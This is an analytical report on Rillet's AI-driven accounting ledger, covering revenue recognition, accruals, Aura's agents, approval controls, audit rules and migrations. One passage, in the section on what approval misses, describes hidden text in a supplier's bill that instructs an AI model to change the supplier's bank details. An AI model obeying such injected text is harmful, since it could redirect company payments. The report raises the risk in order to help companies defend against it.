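This question makes no difference in an example from Rillet that uses the same two amounts. A customer pays an extra $30,000 for a higher tier of service during the last six months of a $120,000 contract. If the two are treated separately, the original contract brings in $10,000 a month and the upgrade brings in $5,000. If they are combined, the $60,000 left on the original contract and the extra $30,000 are spread over six months, which also comes to $15,000 a month. The treatments give different results in the extension example because the added service covers a later period than the original one.

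In Rillet, the accountant carries out the decision by either amending the contract or entering a new one. An amendment replaces the contract from a chosen date and leaves earlier revenue unchanged, according to Rillet's *Managing Contracts*. An amendment therefore suits the combined treatment, and a new contract suits the separate one. The guide recommends amendments for price changes, upsells and shortened terms but doesn't mention extensions, so the accountant has to know the rule to choose correctly.

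Some contract changes require adjusting revenue already recorded. If a customer expands a custom software project halfway through, for example, the new work may be inseparable from the work already done. In that case, the company recalculates how much it should have earned so far and records the difference immediately. Rillet's amendments affect only future revenue, so an accountant would presumably have to enter that adjustment by hand.

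Standalone prices also matter when a contract covers several products. Suppose the company sells a one-year subscription for $120,000 with $12,000 of setup work, and finishes the setup in the first month. If those are also the standalone prices, first-month revenue is $22,000. But if the setup would cost $30,000 on its own, it makes up a fifth of the combined standalone prices, so it gets a fifth of the $132,000 contract, or $26,400. The remaining $105,600 is subscription revenue, at $8,800 a month, and first-month revenue rises to $35,200. Rillet calculates the split automatically and lets users change the standalone price on a contract until the customer has paid an invoice or the company has closed a period containing revenue from the contract.

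If the customer can't use the $120,000 subscription until June 1, two months late, the company might record $12,000 a month until the original end date, or $10,000 a month for a full year from June. The correct schedule depends on whether the customer gets the two lost months back at the end. Rillet's *February Product Updates* describes a setting for choosing between them.

Aura can analyze an uploaded contract under ASC 606, which Rillet calls "highly judgment-driven". Staff can copy or download the written analysis as support for an audit. It could save hours of reading and point out promises that an accountant might miss. But the contract alone can't show whether $30,000 is a standalone price, because that depends on what other customers pay.

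### What a continuous close can mean

Costs are harder to keep current than subscription revenue because suppliers decide when to send their bills. Accountants fill the gaps with accruals, and Rillet tries to draft these automatically. *Rillet Introduces Continuous Close Accruals* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a module that suggests accruals from past data, explains each suggestion in plain language and lets staff edit it before posting. Users can set how far back Aura looks. They can also set a materiality threshold, which determines how large an amount has to be to matter, according to Rillet's *Accruals*.

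These settings can change the results considerably. If a company's hosting bills were $1,000 a month from July to October and $1,600 in November and December, a six-month average would give an accrual of $1,200 for January, while a two-month average would give $1,600. Aura may use a better method than averaging, but the bills alone don't show whether the increase was a holiday peak or lasting growth, which an engineer at the company might know. A $500 threshold that reasonably excludes one missing $400 bill would also exclude 40 of them, totaling $16,000.

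Past bills are even less help with new costs. If the company hires a law firm on January 20, Aura has no earlier invoices from that firm on which to base an estimate. Someone has to tell the accountants about the work or ask the lawyers how many hours they have spent. Other estimates, such as annual bonuses and the share of customers who won't pay, depend on management's expectations as much as on records.

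A continuous close improves on the traditional one by spreading the matching and reviewing over the month. Pascoe points out that the traditional close packs a lot of checking into five to ten days, when accountants are tired and short of time. But a company that locks its books on January 31 has to estimate more bills than one that waits until February 10, so part of the gain in speed comes from accepting less certain figures.

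Contract changes reported after the books are locked also cause trouble, and better communication between the sales team and the accountants would help more than faster software. Suppose the sales team tells the accountants on November 10 that it cut a customer's price from September 15. If September and October are already closed, Rillet doesn't allow an amendment dated in September. The accountants have to work out the effect on the closed month and a half, then either record the correction in November or reopen the earlier months.

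Some customers still have a lot of work at the end of the period. In a16z's sample, companies selling to other businesses had more than four times as much period-end work as those selling to consumers. The firm attributes the difference to more complicated services, which need more judgment. This fits the subscription example, since a consumer paying $20 a month rarely negotiates a six-month extension at half price.

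### Several companies and currencies

If an American parent charges its German subsidiary $20,000 for engineering work, the parent records revenue and the subsidiary records an expense. The group has earned nothing from the charge, so consolidation, which combines the companies' books, removes both entries. Rillet's *Multi-entity & accounting consolidation* says the software does this automatically for each entry between group companies.

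To remove a charge between two companies in the same group, the software has to identify both companies' entries as parts of one transaction. If a subsidiary enters a bill from another group company as if it came from an outside supplier, the expense may stay in the group's accounts. Rillet's *December 2025 Product Update* (2025) announced that users can also enter consolidation adjustments by hand, which suggests that the automatic process doesn't cover every case.

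Amounts in foreign currencies also have to be converted. Rillet's *Consolidated Financial Statements* specifies the month's average exchange rate for revenue and expenses, the month-end rate for assets and debts, and historical rates for the owners' investment. The different rates create a gap, which accountants record in owners' equity as a cumulative translation adjustment.

For example, the parent puts €100,000 into the German subsidiary when a euro is worth $1.10, so its investment is $110,000. The subsidiary earns €10,000 in the first month, which adds $11,200 at the month's average rate of $1.12. If the euro ends the month at $1.15, the subsidiary's €110,000 of net assets is worth $126,500. The investment and profit come to $121,200, so the adjustment is $5,300. This is all arithmetic, so there is no obvious reason to use an AI model for it.

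### Spreadsheets and the incumbents' answer

At a company that does its revenue accounting in spreadsheets, someone exports the new deals from Salesforce and gives each one a row, with $10,000 in each of twelve monthly columns. At the end of each month, they add up the column and enter the total in the ledger as one entry. When the October extension arrives, they have to find and rewrite the deal's row. If nobody tells them about the extension, the sheet keeps showing $10,000 a month until March and nothing after that. To trace a month's revenue to individual contracts, an auditor has to work back through the spreadsheet.

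Rillet avoids most of this because each revenue entry stays linked to its contract, and amending the contract updates the future entries. It also saves accountants from reconciling summaries sent by separate revenue programs such as Zuora Revenue, which calculate revenue outside the ledger.

Incumbents can fairly say that their products automate this too. In Sage Intacct, users enter a contract's dates and price and choose a template. The software then builds a revenue schedule and can post the entries automatically, according to Sage Intacct's *Contract revenue recognition workflow*. Sage Intacct's *Reallocate a revenue schedule* describes a function that spreads the remaining revenue over a new term, which is most of the work in the $7,500 case. Invoices and payments can also trigger ledger entries, according to Sage Intacct's *Contract accounting flow*.

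A NetSuite module automates the deferral and recognition of revenue, according to Oracle's *Straight-Line Revenue Recognition Method Examples*. Oracle's *Viewing Reconciliation Rules* describes how NetSuite matches bank transactions using built-in and custom rules. Sage Intacct translates currencies in consolidated accounts with the same kind of adjustment as Rillet, according to Sage Intacct's *Inter-entity auto-eliminations in Consolidation*.

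SAP and Oracle also offer AI agents for accruals, as Rillet does. SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent Introduction* (2026) describes an agent that calculates and proposes accruals according to the customer's own policy. Oracle's *AI Agent* describes one that helps staff review accruals that are already open.

Rillet acknowledges that the incumbents' revenue modules are mature and have broad features, but objects that they are add-ons to general-purpose systems and usually take months to set up. A company that has never bought or properly configured such a module could gain a lot from Rillet. One whose NetSuite or Intacct system already builds its revenue schedules would gain much less, and the case for switching would depend on how easy Rillet is to use and how well its AI works.

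### When the data is wrong

Automatic feeds save typing, but they also carry mistakes into the ledger. Sacra lists fragile integrations among the main risks to Rillet's business because Rillet has no control over whether another company changes its software or sends worse data.

Missing records are especially hard to notice. A deal won't arrive from Salesforce if its close date is earlier than the feed's start date, if the names of its custom date fields are wrong in Rillet's settings, or if nobody has marked it as won. An administrator who renames one of those date fields in Salesforce could therefore stop new contracts from reaching the ledger. If a deal has no list of products, Rillet assigns it a default product chosen during setup. If that default is a subscription and the deal was for a one-day training course, the software could spread the revenue over months instead of recording it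 on the day of the course.

Duplicates can appear when another program sends a contract, gets no reply and sends it again. If the contract carries a stable reference number, the second copy replaces the first. Without one, Rillet creates a new draft each time. Someone has to approve the drafts, but if they approve both copies of a $120,000 contract, the company will record $20,000 of revenue a month instead of $10,000. When a program updates a customer's address, it has to send the rest of the customer's record too, because any field it leaves out becomes blank.

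Contract data can also be wrong from the start. If Aura reads an end date of March 31 as May 31 and the reviewer misses it, the ledger will spread the $120,000 subscription over fourteen months at $8,571 a month. Revenue will be too low for a year even though every calculation is correct.

Rillet's dashboard shows problems with connected systems, and its review queues list items such as missing account mappings and unusually large adjustments. Rillet also recommends comparing the totals in the billing system with the movements in revenue and deferred revenue. That comparison should reveal a missing invoice or a duplicate contract, but not the wrong end date, because the customer was billed the right amount. Someone has to check the dates against the signed contract.

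## What the AI agents do and who approves their work

Aura prepares much of the material that accountants then have to check. It answers questions about the books, drafts journal entries and emails, and runs longer jobs on a schedule. When ICONIQ first invested in 2025, Rillet's agents covered accruals, audit preparation and anomaly detection. That November, Rillet launched a wider set, which *November 2025 Product Update* (Pascoe, 2025) describes as helpers for very specific jobs. For example, one reads contracts, and another explains why an account has changed from one period to the next, which is called flux analysis. Users can pick the agents themselves or let the software choose.

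### One-off requests and scheduled work

Doades's *Workflows Your Team Can Automate* divides Aura into Chat, for one-off requests, and Flow, for repeated work. Rillet's help pages call what appear to be the same features Assistant and Agents, so "agent" can mean either a specialized tool or a whole saved workflow.

In Chat, a user types a question, such as why software expenses rose 40 percent in a month. Aura retrieves the data, analyzes it and returns a table or summary, or reports that the data isn't available, according to Rillet's *Getting Started with Aura Assistant*. Chat can also draft entries. One of Doades's sample prompts asks for an $18,000 "prepaid insurance accrual" over twelve months, or $1,500 a month. Insurance paid for in advance is a prepaid cost, not an accrued one, so the prompt mixes up two terms. A language model would probably infer the right meaning, as an accountant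 would, but someone should still check the accounts it chose.

Doades writes that Aura "can't hallucinate a number that isn't there" because every answer traces back to a real transaction. Tracing makes an invented figure easy to spot, but Aura could still use a real figure from the wrong month or subsidiary.

In Flow, the user describes a job in plain English, and Aura turns it into an ordered list of tasks. The user can edit each task's instructions and add tasks, then run the plan, schedule it or save it for colleagues, according to Rillet's *Aura Agents*. Doades explains that for a 13-week cash forecast, three agents work on customer invoices, supplier bills and reporting at the same time, and Aura combines the results.

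Tasks that only read data run without approval. When a task would create, change or send something, the workflow pauses and shows a card where the user can approve, edit or reject the action. Scheduled workflows pause too, so a job that starts at 11 p.m. and drafts an entry will usually be waiting for approval the next morning.

Rillet's *Aura AI*, the main guide to these features, doesn't name the company that supplies Aura's models. Rillet offers a connection that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, access Rillet's data, but it would work whichever models Aura used, so it doesn't identify the supplier. Customers have good reason to ask who the supplier is, because it may process their financial records and a new version of its model could change the entries that Aura drafts.

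### Claude and other outside tools

The connection to Claude uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI applications to other software. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The AI model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. If a user asks Claude to record a $5,000 bill from a new supplier, Claude might call one tool to add a record for the supplier and another to create the bill.

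Rillet lists Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf as compatible. The tools in Anthropic's directory entry for Rillet can amend contracts, record bill payments and delete customers and vendors, as well as look up figures. Anthropic warns in the entry that it cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended.

Several of Rillet's controls still apply when an outside tool makes the request. According to Block's *Rillet MCP*, Claude can't post to a locked period, and a company can give analysts and outside advisers read-only API keys (long passwords for software). Rillet attributes an entry created through Claude to the key's owner. That makes someone responsible for the entry, but the name alone doesn't show whether the owner typed it or an AI generated it. The payments company Stripe makes this distinction. According to its *Set up two-party approvals*, customers can tag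 a key as belonging to an agent and require approval for payouts and certain other actions started with that key.

Attribution also depends on users keeping their keys private. Rillet's setup guide suggests that users who have trouble logging in save the key in the instructions of a Claude project. If a user shares that project, a colleague might be able to create entries under the user's name. Rillet also supports OAuth2 login, which avoids this problem if each person signs in with their own account.

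### From a variance to an accrual

Suppose a company's marketing expense falls from $40,000 in September to $24,000 in October, and on November 3 a staff accountant asks Aura why. (The company is invented, but the steps follow Rillet's help pages.) Aura reads the account's transactions for both months and compares them by supplier. An advertising agency that billed $16,000 in each of the previous six months has sent nothing for October. The accountant asks for an accrual, and Aura drafts one dated October 31:

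| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expense | $16,000 | |
| Accrued liabilities | | $16,000 |

The accountant checks the draft on the approval card and approves it. If the company requires a second approval for entries like this, the entry stays "Pending Approval" until another person, such as the controller, accepts it. Users can't approve entries they created, according to Rillet's *Journal Entry Approvals*.

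A link below Aura's answer opens a graph of the steps it took to reach the $16,000, with links to the underlying bills, according to Rillet's *Audit Trail*. In Rillet's example of an entry for bad debts, the graph might show Aura checking which accounts to use, retrieving overdue invoices, reviewing past credits to customers and calculating the amount.

Aura also saves a file of the exact data it had when it ran, a feature that Sacra dates to July 2026. The file is useful because the ledger keeps changing. For example, the agency's bill might arrive on November 12 and be recorded under October, whose books are still open. An auditor who asks Aura the same question in January would then find an October bill and no obvious reason for an accrual. The saved file would show that the bill was missing on November 3.

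Rillet keeps a separate log of changes to contracts, settings, user roles and other records. According to Rillet's *Audit Logging and Activity History*, not even Rillet's administrators can edit or delete the log's entries. The guide lists journal entries among the records covered but says their history has not yet moved into this log, so an auditor has to look in two places. Users can delete their conversations with Aura, so an auditor should confirm that the reasoning and the data file survive the deletion.

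### Does every posting need approval?

Some postings in Rillet don't need a person's approval, although the company has sometimes written as if they all did. In the blog post on controls, Pascoe says that every AI suggestion needs explicit approval before anything posts and that "nothing happens automatically". Sacra repeats the claim, but the funding release promises approval only "where necessary".

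The release is more accurate. In a guide for prospective customers dated two weeks before the funding news, Rillet (2026) says that each customer decides which AI proposals need human review and which post automatically, depending on how much risk it will accept. But according to the help pages, Aura's workflows always pause before they change data. Both can be true if the pause applies to Chat and Flow and automatic posting applies to other AI features, such as bank matching, but Rillet doesn't specify which features can post without review.

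Many entries also reach the ledger without going through Chat or Flow. Rillet's *AP accounting, simplified* says that bills and card transactions from connected systems post "without additional human intervention". A manager may have approved the spending in a program such as Brex, but that is different from approving how the company accounts for it. Customers who make hundreds of card payments to the same suppliers can turn on Quick Entries, which create the journal entries automatically. a16z found that 99.86 percent of entries post without a human keystroke, which would be impossible if a person had to click on each one.

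| Type of posting | Who approves it in Rillet |
|---|---|
| Entry drafted in Chat or Flow | The user, then a second person if the company's rules require one |
| Journal entry created by an outside AI tool | Whoever the company's rules require for a manual entry |
| Bill or card payment from a connected system | Possibly nobody in Rillet |
| Quick Entry | Different rules from manual entries |

Each customer sets rules that determine whether anyone besides the user sees an AI-drafted entry. The rules can use conditions such as the amount, account, subsidiary or creator, according to Rillet's *Set Up Journal Entry Approval Workflow*. Rillet checks the rules in order and applies only the first one that matches. Suppose a company's first rule sends entries over $1,000 to a senior accountant, and its second sends entries over $100,000 to the finance chief. A $150,000 entry matches the first rule,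 so the finance chief doesn't have to approve it unless the company swaps the two rules.

Entries awaiting a second approval also appear in the financial statements. Rillet does this so that staff can finish reconciliations without waiting for approvers, and it updates the figures if someone rejects an entry. In the marketing example, the $16,000 would have reduced October's profit before the controller looked at it. A finance chief could then include it in a report to the board without realizing it was provisional. Users can filter pending entries out of the general ledger report, and anyone preparing figures for outsiders should probably do so.

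### The rules for listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. Management must also assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. These controls are the procedures that keep material errors and fraud out of the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them. Newly listed companies don't have to include the assessment until their second annual report. Most private companies are outside these rules, but those preparing to list usually start complying early.

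The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets management choose a recognized framework for the assessment. Most companies use the one from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. It has five components: the company's general attitude to control, its assessment of risks, control activities, the flow of information, and monitoring. Approving a journal entry is one control activity, so a company that approves every entry but never considers how its AI might fail would still be weak on risk assessment.

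Separation of duties is another control activity. Companies divide the work of preparing entries, approving them, handling cash and reconciling accounts to stop one person from both making a false entry and hiding it. Rillet's customers can set permissions for each role and each subsidiary, down to whether an analyst may view, create or delete a cash transaction. One-person finance teams can't divide the work this way, so Rillet suggests they appoint an executive or an outside reviewer as approver.

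Pascoe proposes treating the AI as the preparer and the human as the approver, like any other pair of colleagues. This is a weaker check than having two people, because a dishonest accountant could tell Aura to draft a false $50,000 entry and then approve it. The record would show an AI preparer and a human approver, but only one person would have made the decision. A human colleague might have refused to prepare the entry or reported it. The rule that somebody other than an entry's creator must approve it protects the company here if the company applies the rule to such entries and Rillet treats the accountant as the creator.

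Pascoe also writes that an AI that can both suggest and post an entry without human approval violates separation of duties, "full stop". That is a reasonable company policy, but American law is more flexible. The Securities Exchange Act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A specific authorization covers one transaction, while a general one is a policy, such as letting software record bank fees below $100. Accounting programs have posted monthly depreciation under such policies for decades, without anyone approving each entry.

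Neither the Exchange Act nor Sarbanes-Oxley treats AI agents as a special case, so a listed company can let an agent post some entries unattended. Management would still have to show that its other controls would prevent or catch a material error. This is harder for an agent's entries than for depreciation, because a language model, unlike a fixed formula, may give different answers from the same inputs.

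### What auditors test

Auditors follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees. They first consider whether a control would work if people carried it out properly, and then whether people did. To find out, they interview staff, watch them work, inspect documents and repeat some of the checks themselves. For the marketing accrual, an auditor might ask the controller what they looked at before approving the $16,000, then compare the figure with the agency's contract.

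PCAOB staff warned auditors in 2013 that a signature on a review provides little or no evidence that the review was effective. Pascoe advises customers to tell their auditors that the control is "the human authorization process", so the auditors will want to know how carefully people review the drafts they authorize. A record of 2,000 approvals and no rejections could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the reviewers weren't reading them.

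Auditors also test the general controls around the software, such as who can change its settings and how the company handles updates. If these are sound and a conventional automated control hasn't changed, PCAOB standards let auditors rely partly on earlier tests of it. Relying on earlier tests is harder with an AI model. Pascoe acknowledges that updating or retraining a model is a system change, and says such changes should be tested, approved and reversible. Customers depend on Rillet to do this and, if the model comes from another company, on that company to give notice of new versions.

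Rillet says it has a SOC 1 Type II report, which covers part of this problem. For such a report, an independent auditor tests whether the service provider's controls that affect its customers' accounts worked over a period of months. A customer's auditor can use the report instead of inspecting Rillet's systems, after checking that it covers the right period and the relevant AI features. The report also lists what customers must do themselves, which typically includes reviewing access rights, but it doesn't show whether a particular controller noticed an incorrect accrual.

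Auditors test for fraud separately. Under PCAOB standards, they should look at journal entries with suspicious features, including entries to rarely used accounts, those made late in the period with little explanation, and those made by people who don't normally make them. Aura's written rationale could make checking for little explanation less useful, because even a bad entry would come with a fluent paragraph. Claude's entries are attributed to the owner of the key, which makes them harder to pick out by creator.

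Newer PCAOB amendments, which apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, cover auditors' use of software to analyze whole sets of records. Auditors must investigate the items the software flags. They must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them, which for a Rillet customer could include payment data from Stripe. Having every record in one ledger makes the analysis easier to run, but the auditor still has to consider whether the records arrived complete and unaltered.

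Pascoe's advice for auditors wrongly cites the accounting standard ASC 250 for a requirement to support estimates. That standard mainly covers changes in accounting methods and estimates, and the correction of errors. The general duty to keep accurate records in reasonable detail comes from the Exchange Act, and the saved data file should still help with that duty.

### What approval misses

A plausible draft can be wrong because of facts that aren't in the ledger. Suppose the marketing director cut the agency's work at the start of October and agreed to a $10,000 fee, but didn't tell anyone in finance. Aura's $16,000 accrual matches six months of bills and its reasoning is easy to follow, so the controller approves it. When the $10,000 bill arrives in November, after the October books have closed, the company records the $6,000 difference as a reduction in November's marketing expense. This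 leaves October's expense $6,000 too high and November's $6,000 too low.

In this case, the audit trail would accurately show the six bills, the calculation, the draft and both approvals, but the accrual would still be wrong. DualEntry, a competing accounting startup, advises users to add context that AI can't infer to its explanations of variances, including management decisions and contract changes. That is good advice, but it works only if the person reviewing the draft knows about the decision.

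A language model's written reasoning may also not accurately describe how it reached its answer. The saved data file is better evidence because an auditor can redo the calculation from it without trusting the explanation.

Time also limits how carefully drafts get reviewed. A controller who spends a minute on each of 300 drafts needs five hours. Spending ten seconds on each cuts the total to 50 minutes, but ten seconds is only enough to glance at the amount, not to open a contract. Rillet also lets approvers select many entries and approve them together. This makes sense for routine entries that someone has already checked against a schedule, but approvers can also do it with entries they haven't read.

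Good drafts can make reviewers less careful. If 297 of the 300 drafts are right, someone who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time and rarely gets feedback about the other three. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust automated systems too much. Because of it, when an agent's error rate falls, errors in the books may not fall by as much.

Reviewers also approve or reject only what the agent drafted, so an accrual that Aura never proposed doesn't appear in their queue. Finding it takes a separate check, such as asking each department what work it ordered and hasn't yet paid for.

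Mistakes in Aura's memory can spread more widely. Aura keeps a company's policies and preferences between sessions, so people don't have to repeat them. If someone wrongly tells it to record conference tickets as office costs, it may do so for months. A reviewer who sees the same treatment every time has little reason to question it.

Documents from outsiders are also a security risk. A supplier's bill could contain hidden text instructing an AI model to change the supplier's bank details. A person reviewing the approval card can stop this only if the card shows the new details and the person compares them with the old ones.

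### Making review more reliable

Materiality thresholds save reviewers time by hiding small items. Sage Intacct's automatic check for unusual entries skips any transaction below an amount the customer sets, according to the company's *Customize GL Outlier Detection*. Pascoe suggests that Rillet's users write the threshold for a flux analysis into the prompt, but also describes thresholds as tested, version-controlled controls. A number in a settings page is easier to test than an instruction to a language model, which might misread it. A company could get closer to Pascoe's description by saving the prompt as a Flow and restricting who can edit it.

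Thresholds also give dishonest employees a number to stay under. Doades suggests a daily scan for transactions over $10,000, unusual vendors and entries outside the normal range of accounts. An employee who made twelve false entries of $9,500, to a familiar vendor and an ordinary account, would move $114,000 without triggering the scan. Adding up each vendor's payments over a quarter would help catch this.

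Pascoe argues that continuous checking is better than sampling because the software tests every journal entry, where an auditor might test 25. But anomaly detection, unlike an auditor's test, flags entries that don't fit the usual pattern, and the agency's wrong $16,000 accrual does fit it. The correct figure of $10,000 would have been more likely to trigger an alert. If Aura both drafts and scans the entries, it may also make the same mistake twice.

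Checking a random sample of entries against the original documents can find errors that look normal. If 5 percent of entries are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28 percent chance of containing no errors (0.95 to the 25th power). With 59 entries, the chance falls just below 5 percent. A company that checks 59 entries and finds nothing wrong can be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 5 percent, although it will not have found every error. The sample should include entries that posted automatically, since nobody else has looked at them.

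Fixed-rule checks are useful when a company can state in advance what counts as an error. Software can reject a duplicate invoice number, a posting to a closed month or an accrual above the monthly fee in the supplier's contract. The last check would have caught the $16,000 if someone had entered the agency's new fee. The rules apply the same way every time, and an auditor can test them by submitting an entry that should fail.

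Comparing old accruals with the bills that later arrived also takes little work. The agency's accrual was $6,000 too high, which might be bad luck. If most of the year's accruals turn out too high, probably either the agent's method is biased or managers are nudging the estimates. The saved data files would help to tell which, because they show what data Aura had for each estimate. Auditors make a similar comparison for significant estimates when they look for fraud.

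These checks are a good reason to require approval only "where necessary". If 240 of the controller's 300 drafts are routine entries that fixed rules and a random sample can cover, the controller can use the same five hours to spend five minutes on each of the other 60, which is enough time to open the agency's contract or call the marketing director.

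## How companies change ledgers and who competes for them

Before Aura can draft an accrual, someone has to move the customer's books out of the old ledger. Accountants dread this because the company has to keep sending invoices and paying staff during the move, and a mistake can stay hidden until an audit. O'Driscoll and colleagues, whose firm invested in Rillet, say getting it wrong is "disastrous".

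### Moving the books

A software company that leaves QuickBooks on September 30 and starts using Rillet on October 1 must first match each old account with a new one. It might have separate accounts for engineering and marketing software, while the new ledger uses a single software account and labels each entry with a department. If someone maps customers' prepayments, a liability, to sales, the books will still balance, but the company will seem to have earned money for services it still owes.

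Next, the team loads the closing balances from September 30:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $400,000 | |
| Accounts receivable | $200,000 | |
| Accounts payable | | $50,000 |
| Deferred revenue | | $250,000 |
| Owners' equity | | $300,000 |

One journal entry can load these totals, but the new ledger also needs the unpaid invoices, so that October's payments can be matched to them, and the contracts, so that October's revenue can be calculated. Suppose the unpaid invoices add up to only $188,000 of the $200,000 total. The other $12,000 might be an invoice that nobody exported, or an adjustment that someone typed straight into the old ledger years ago. The team can also record the same money twice by loading the $200,000 total and then importing the invoices as new ones.

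The company also has to decide how much history to move to the new ledger. Monthly totals for 150 accounts over two years come to 3,600 figures, enough to compare this October with last October. The individual transactions could number in the hundreds of thousands and take much longer to clean, but the agents are less useful without them. To explain a fall in marketing expense, for example, Aura has to compare spending with each supplier from month to month, which it can't do with monthly account totals.

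Some companies then run both systems for a month or more and compare the results. This is a thorough test, but the accountants do much of their work twice. Rebuilding a month that the company has already closed takes less work. If QuickBooks showed a September profit of $84,000 and Rillet shows $81,500, the team looks for the cause of the $2,500 difference. It could be a mapping error, or just the effect of counting revenue by day instead of by month.

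At the end of October, the team closes the books in the new ledger for the first time. It checks that the cash balance matches the bank's records and that the invoices and contracts add up to the balances they support. The company should keep access to the old system, because auditors may want to see the records behind earlier entries. Auditors also have more to test if the company switches partway through a financial year, since that year's figures come from two systems.

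Rillet's team, led by certified public accountants (CPAs), does most of this work. According to Rillet's *Live in weeks. Closed by CPAs*, the customer only has to confirm that the result looks right. That can still take some work, because Rillet's accountants might find the unexplained $12,000 but need someone at the company to tell them what it was. *Rillet Review*, from the review site Audit Friendly, adds that the customer's staff still have to design the accounts and decide how much history to keep. Software vendors fund the site, though it says they can't edit its reviews.

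### Six weeks or nine months

Rillet says a typical implementation takes four to six weeks, depending on the complexity of the business and the amount of history. On its implementation page, the company promises six weeks. Audit Friendly found another file on Rillet's website that lists four to eight weeks for $10,000. Rillet doesn't say how many customers finish on time.

| Project | Time | Source of the figure |
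|---|---|---|
| Rillet | 4 to 8 weeks | Rillet |
| Sage Intacct, finance only | 2 to 3 months | Audit Friendly |
| NetSuite, one company with standard processes | 4 to 6 months | Concentrus |
| NetSuite, several companies with complex processes | 9 to 12 months | Concentrus |
| ERP projects of all kinds | 9 months on average | Panorama |

The NetSuite figures come from the *NetSuite Implementation Guide* by Concentrus, a NetSuite consultancy. The overall average comes from Panorama Consulting Group's 2025 survey, reported in *Independent Report Examines ERP Implementation Outcomes*. A year earlier, the average was 15.5 months. Panorama says its respondents were similar in both years and suggests that cloud software explains the fall, but a drop of more than 40 percent in one year makes it hard to rely on either average.

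Many ERP projects also cover factories, warehouses or purchasing, so it is fairest to compare Rillet with finance-only projects. On these figures, Rillet would be roughly twice as fast as Sage Intacct. Rillet says on its implementation page that older systems take at least six months to implement, but Rillet (2026), a comparison with NetSuite, gives four to six months as typical.

Surveys find that overruns are common. Accounting Today's *A third of enterprise software projects hit time, cost overruns* cites another Panorama study in which 55 percent of organizations finished within budget and 58 percent on time. SAP migrations do much worse. ISG's *Only 15% of SAP Migrations Are on Time and on Budget* found that 58 percent were both late and over budget. Panorama and ISG both sell advice on such projects, so they have some interest in making the work look difficult.

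Gartner's *Enterprise Resource Planning to Optimize Operations* predicts that by 2027, more than 70 percent of recent ERP projects will fall short of their original business case, and up to a quarter of those, or about one project in six overall, will fail catastrophically. Falling short can include small misses, such as shortening the close by four days instead of the promised five. TechTarget's *Why ERP initiatives struggle to deliver business value* dates the prediction to 2024 and notes that comprehensive data on outcomes is limited.

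Rillet's Minakshi Gutgutia says on the implementation page that the company has a "100% implementation success rate". The page doesn't define success, so a customer that went live three months late might count.

Rillet's best-documented example is OnlineMedEd, a medical education company. According to Rillet (2025), OnlineMedEd took more than six months to move from QuickBooks to NetSuite, and its staff then spent another three correcting errors. The company later moved to Rillet and cut its costs by more than half. An accounting manager called the second move "seamless", but Rillet (2025) doesn't give its length. Rillet chose this customer to write about, and the second move may have been easier partly because the staff had already cleaned up the records.

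Rillet's migration times probably describe its simpler customers. Rillet concedes on its comparison page that replacing a heavily customized NetSuite system is "a multi-year program" and that the cost can outweigh the gain. Kopp said in Oak HC/FT's *Rillet's Nicolas Kopp on Building the AI-Native ERP* (2026) that Rillet is nevertheless moving complex enterprises off Oracle Fusion, SAP and Workday, but he didn't say how long those moves took.

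### Where the customers come from

In August 2025, about 70 percent of Rillet's customers had come from QuickBooks and Xero and 30 percent from NetSuite and Sage Intacct, according to TBPN Digest's *Rillet raises $70M Series B co-led by a16z and Iconic* (2025), a summary of an interview with Kopp. A year later, Malhotra reported a different mix. The customer numbers below were calculated by multiplying those percentages by Rillet's rounded totals.

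| Previous system | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks or Xero | 70% (140) | 50% (300), all from Intuit |
| NetSuite or Sage Intacct | 30% (60) | 30% (180) |
| Oracle, SAP, Workday or Microsoft | None listed | 20% (120) |

Malhotra doesn't give a source for the 2026 split. The newsletter's story of a 48-hour deal matches one that Forkast credits to TechCrunch, so the split may also come from TechCrunch's reporting, and ultimately from Rillet. When Oak HC/FT, a Rillet investor, asked Kopp how many customers had left Oracle, SAP, Workday or another ERP, Kopp named the systems but gave no number.

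If the split covers all 600 customers, and few have left, Rillet added about 160 from small-business packages and 240 from ERPs. ERPs would then account for 60 percent of the new customers, twice the share among customers a year earlier. But Malhotra also discusses the figures as if they described only new customers. In that case, the larger systems would account for 80 of the 600, or 13 percent. Either way, Rillet has moved toward bigger companies, as ICONIQ says.

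The 20 percent may also include some fairly small companies. Kopp's list of replaced systems includes Microsoft's Great Plains, an old package that many small and medium-sized businesses use. Microsoft plans to end regular support for it in 2029, so its users have to switch to other software. A company that leaves it for Rillet hasn't necessarily rejected a modern competitor.

Malhotra sees the whole customer mix as evidence that incumbents never had a firm hold on their customers. That's too strong for the half that came from Intuit. Companies have always outgrown QuickBooks, so most of these customers would have changed ledgers anyway, and Rillet mainly had to beat NetSuite and Sage Intacct for their business. The customers who left NetSuite are better evidence, since many of them could have avoided a migration by staying. The Information's term for Rillet and similar startups, "QuickBooks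 challengers", fits the largest group of customers better than Rillet's talk of unseating Oracle and SAP.

Not all companies that move from QuickBooks to Rillet are small, however. Audit Friendly cites a Reddit post about a company with roughly $150 million of annual recurring revenue that left QuickBooks Online for Rillet in late 2024 and is happy with the change.

Kopp also told Lichtenberg that 40 percent of all customers were outside tech, but told Oak HC/FT that the figure was 40 percent of net new customers. If Rillet added 400 customers and 160 of them were outside tech, those 160 would be 27 percent of its roughly 600 customers. For the overall share to reach 40 percent, another 80 of the roughly 200 earlier customers would have to be outside tech.

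Malhotra wants Rillet's unpublished retention figures broken down by customers' previous system. That would be useful because customers from different systems might leave for different reasons. A startup that outgrew QuickBooks could later outgrow Rillet, for instance if it starts making physical products and needs to run a warehouse. A company that has already left NetSuite for Rillet might be more willing than most to switch again.

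### Accounting firms as partners

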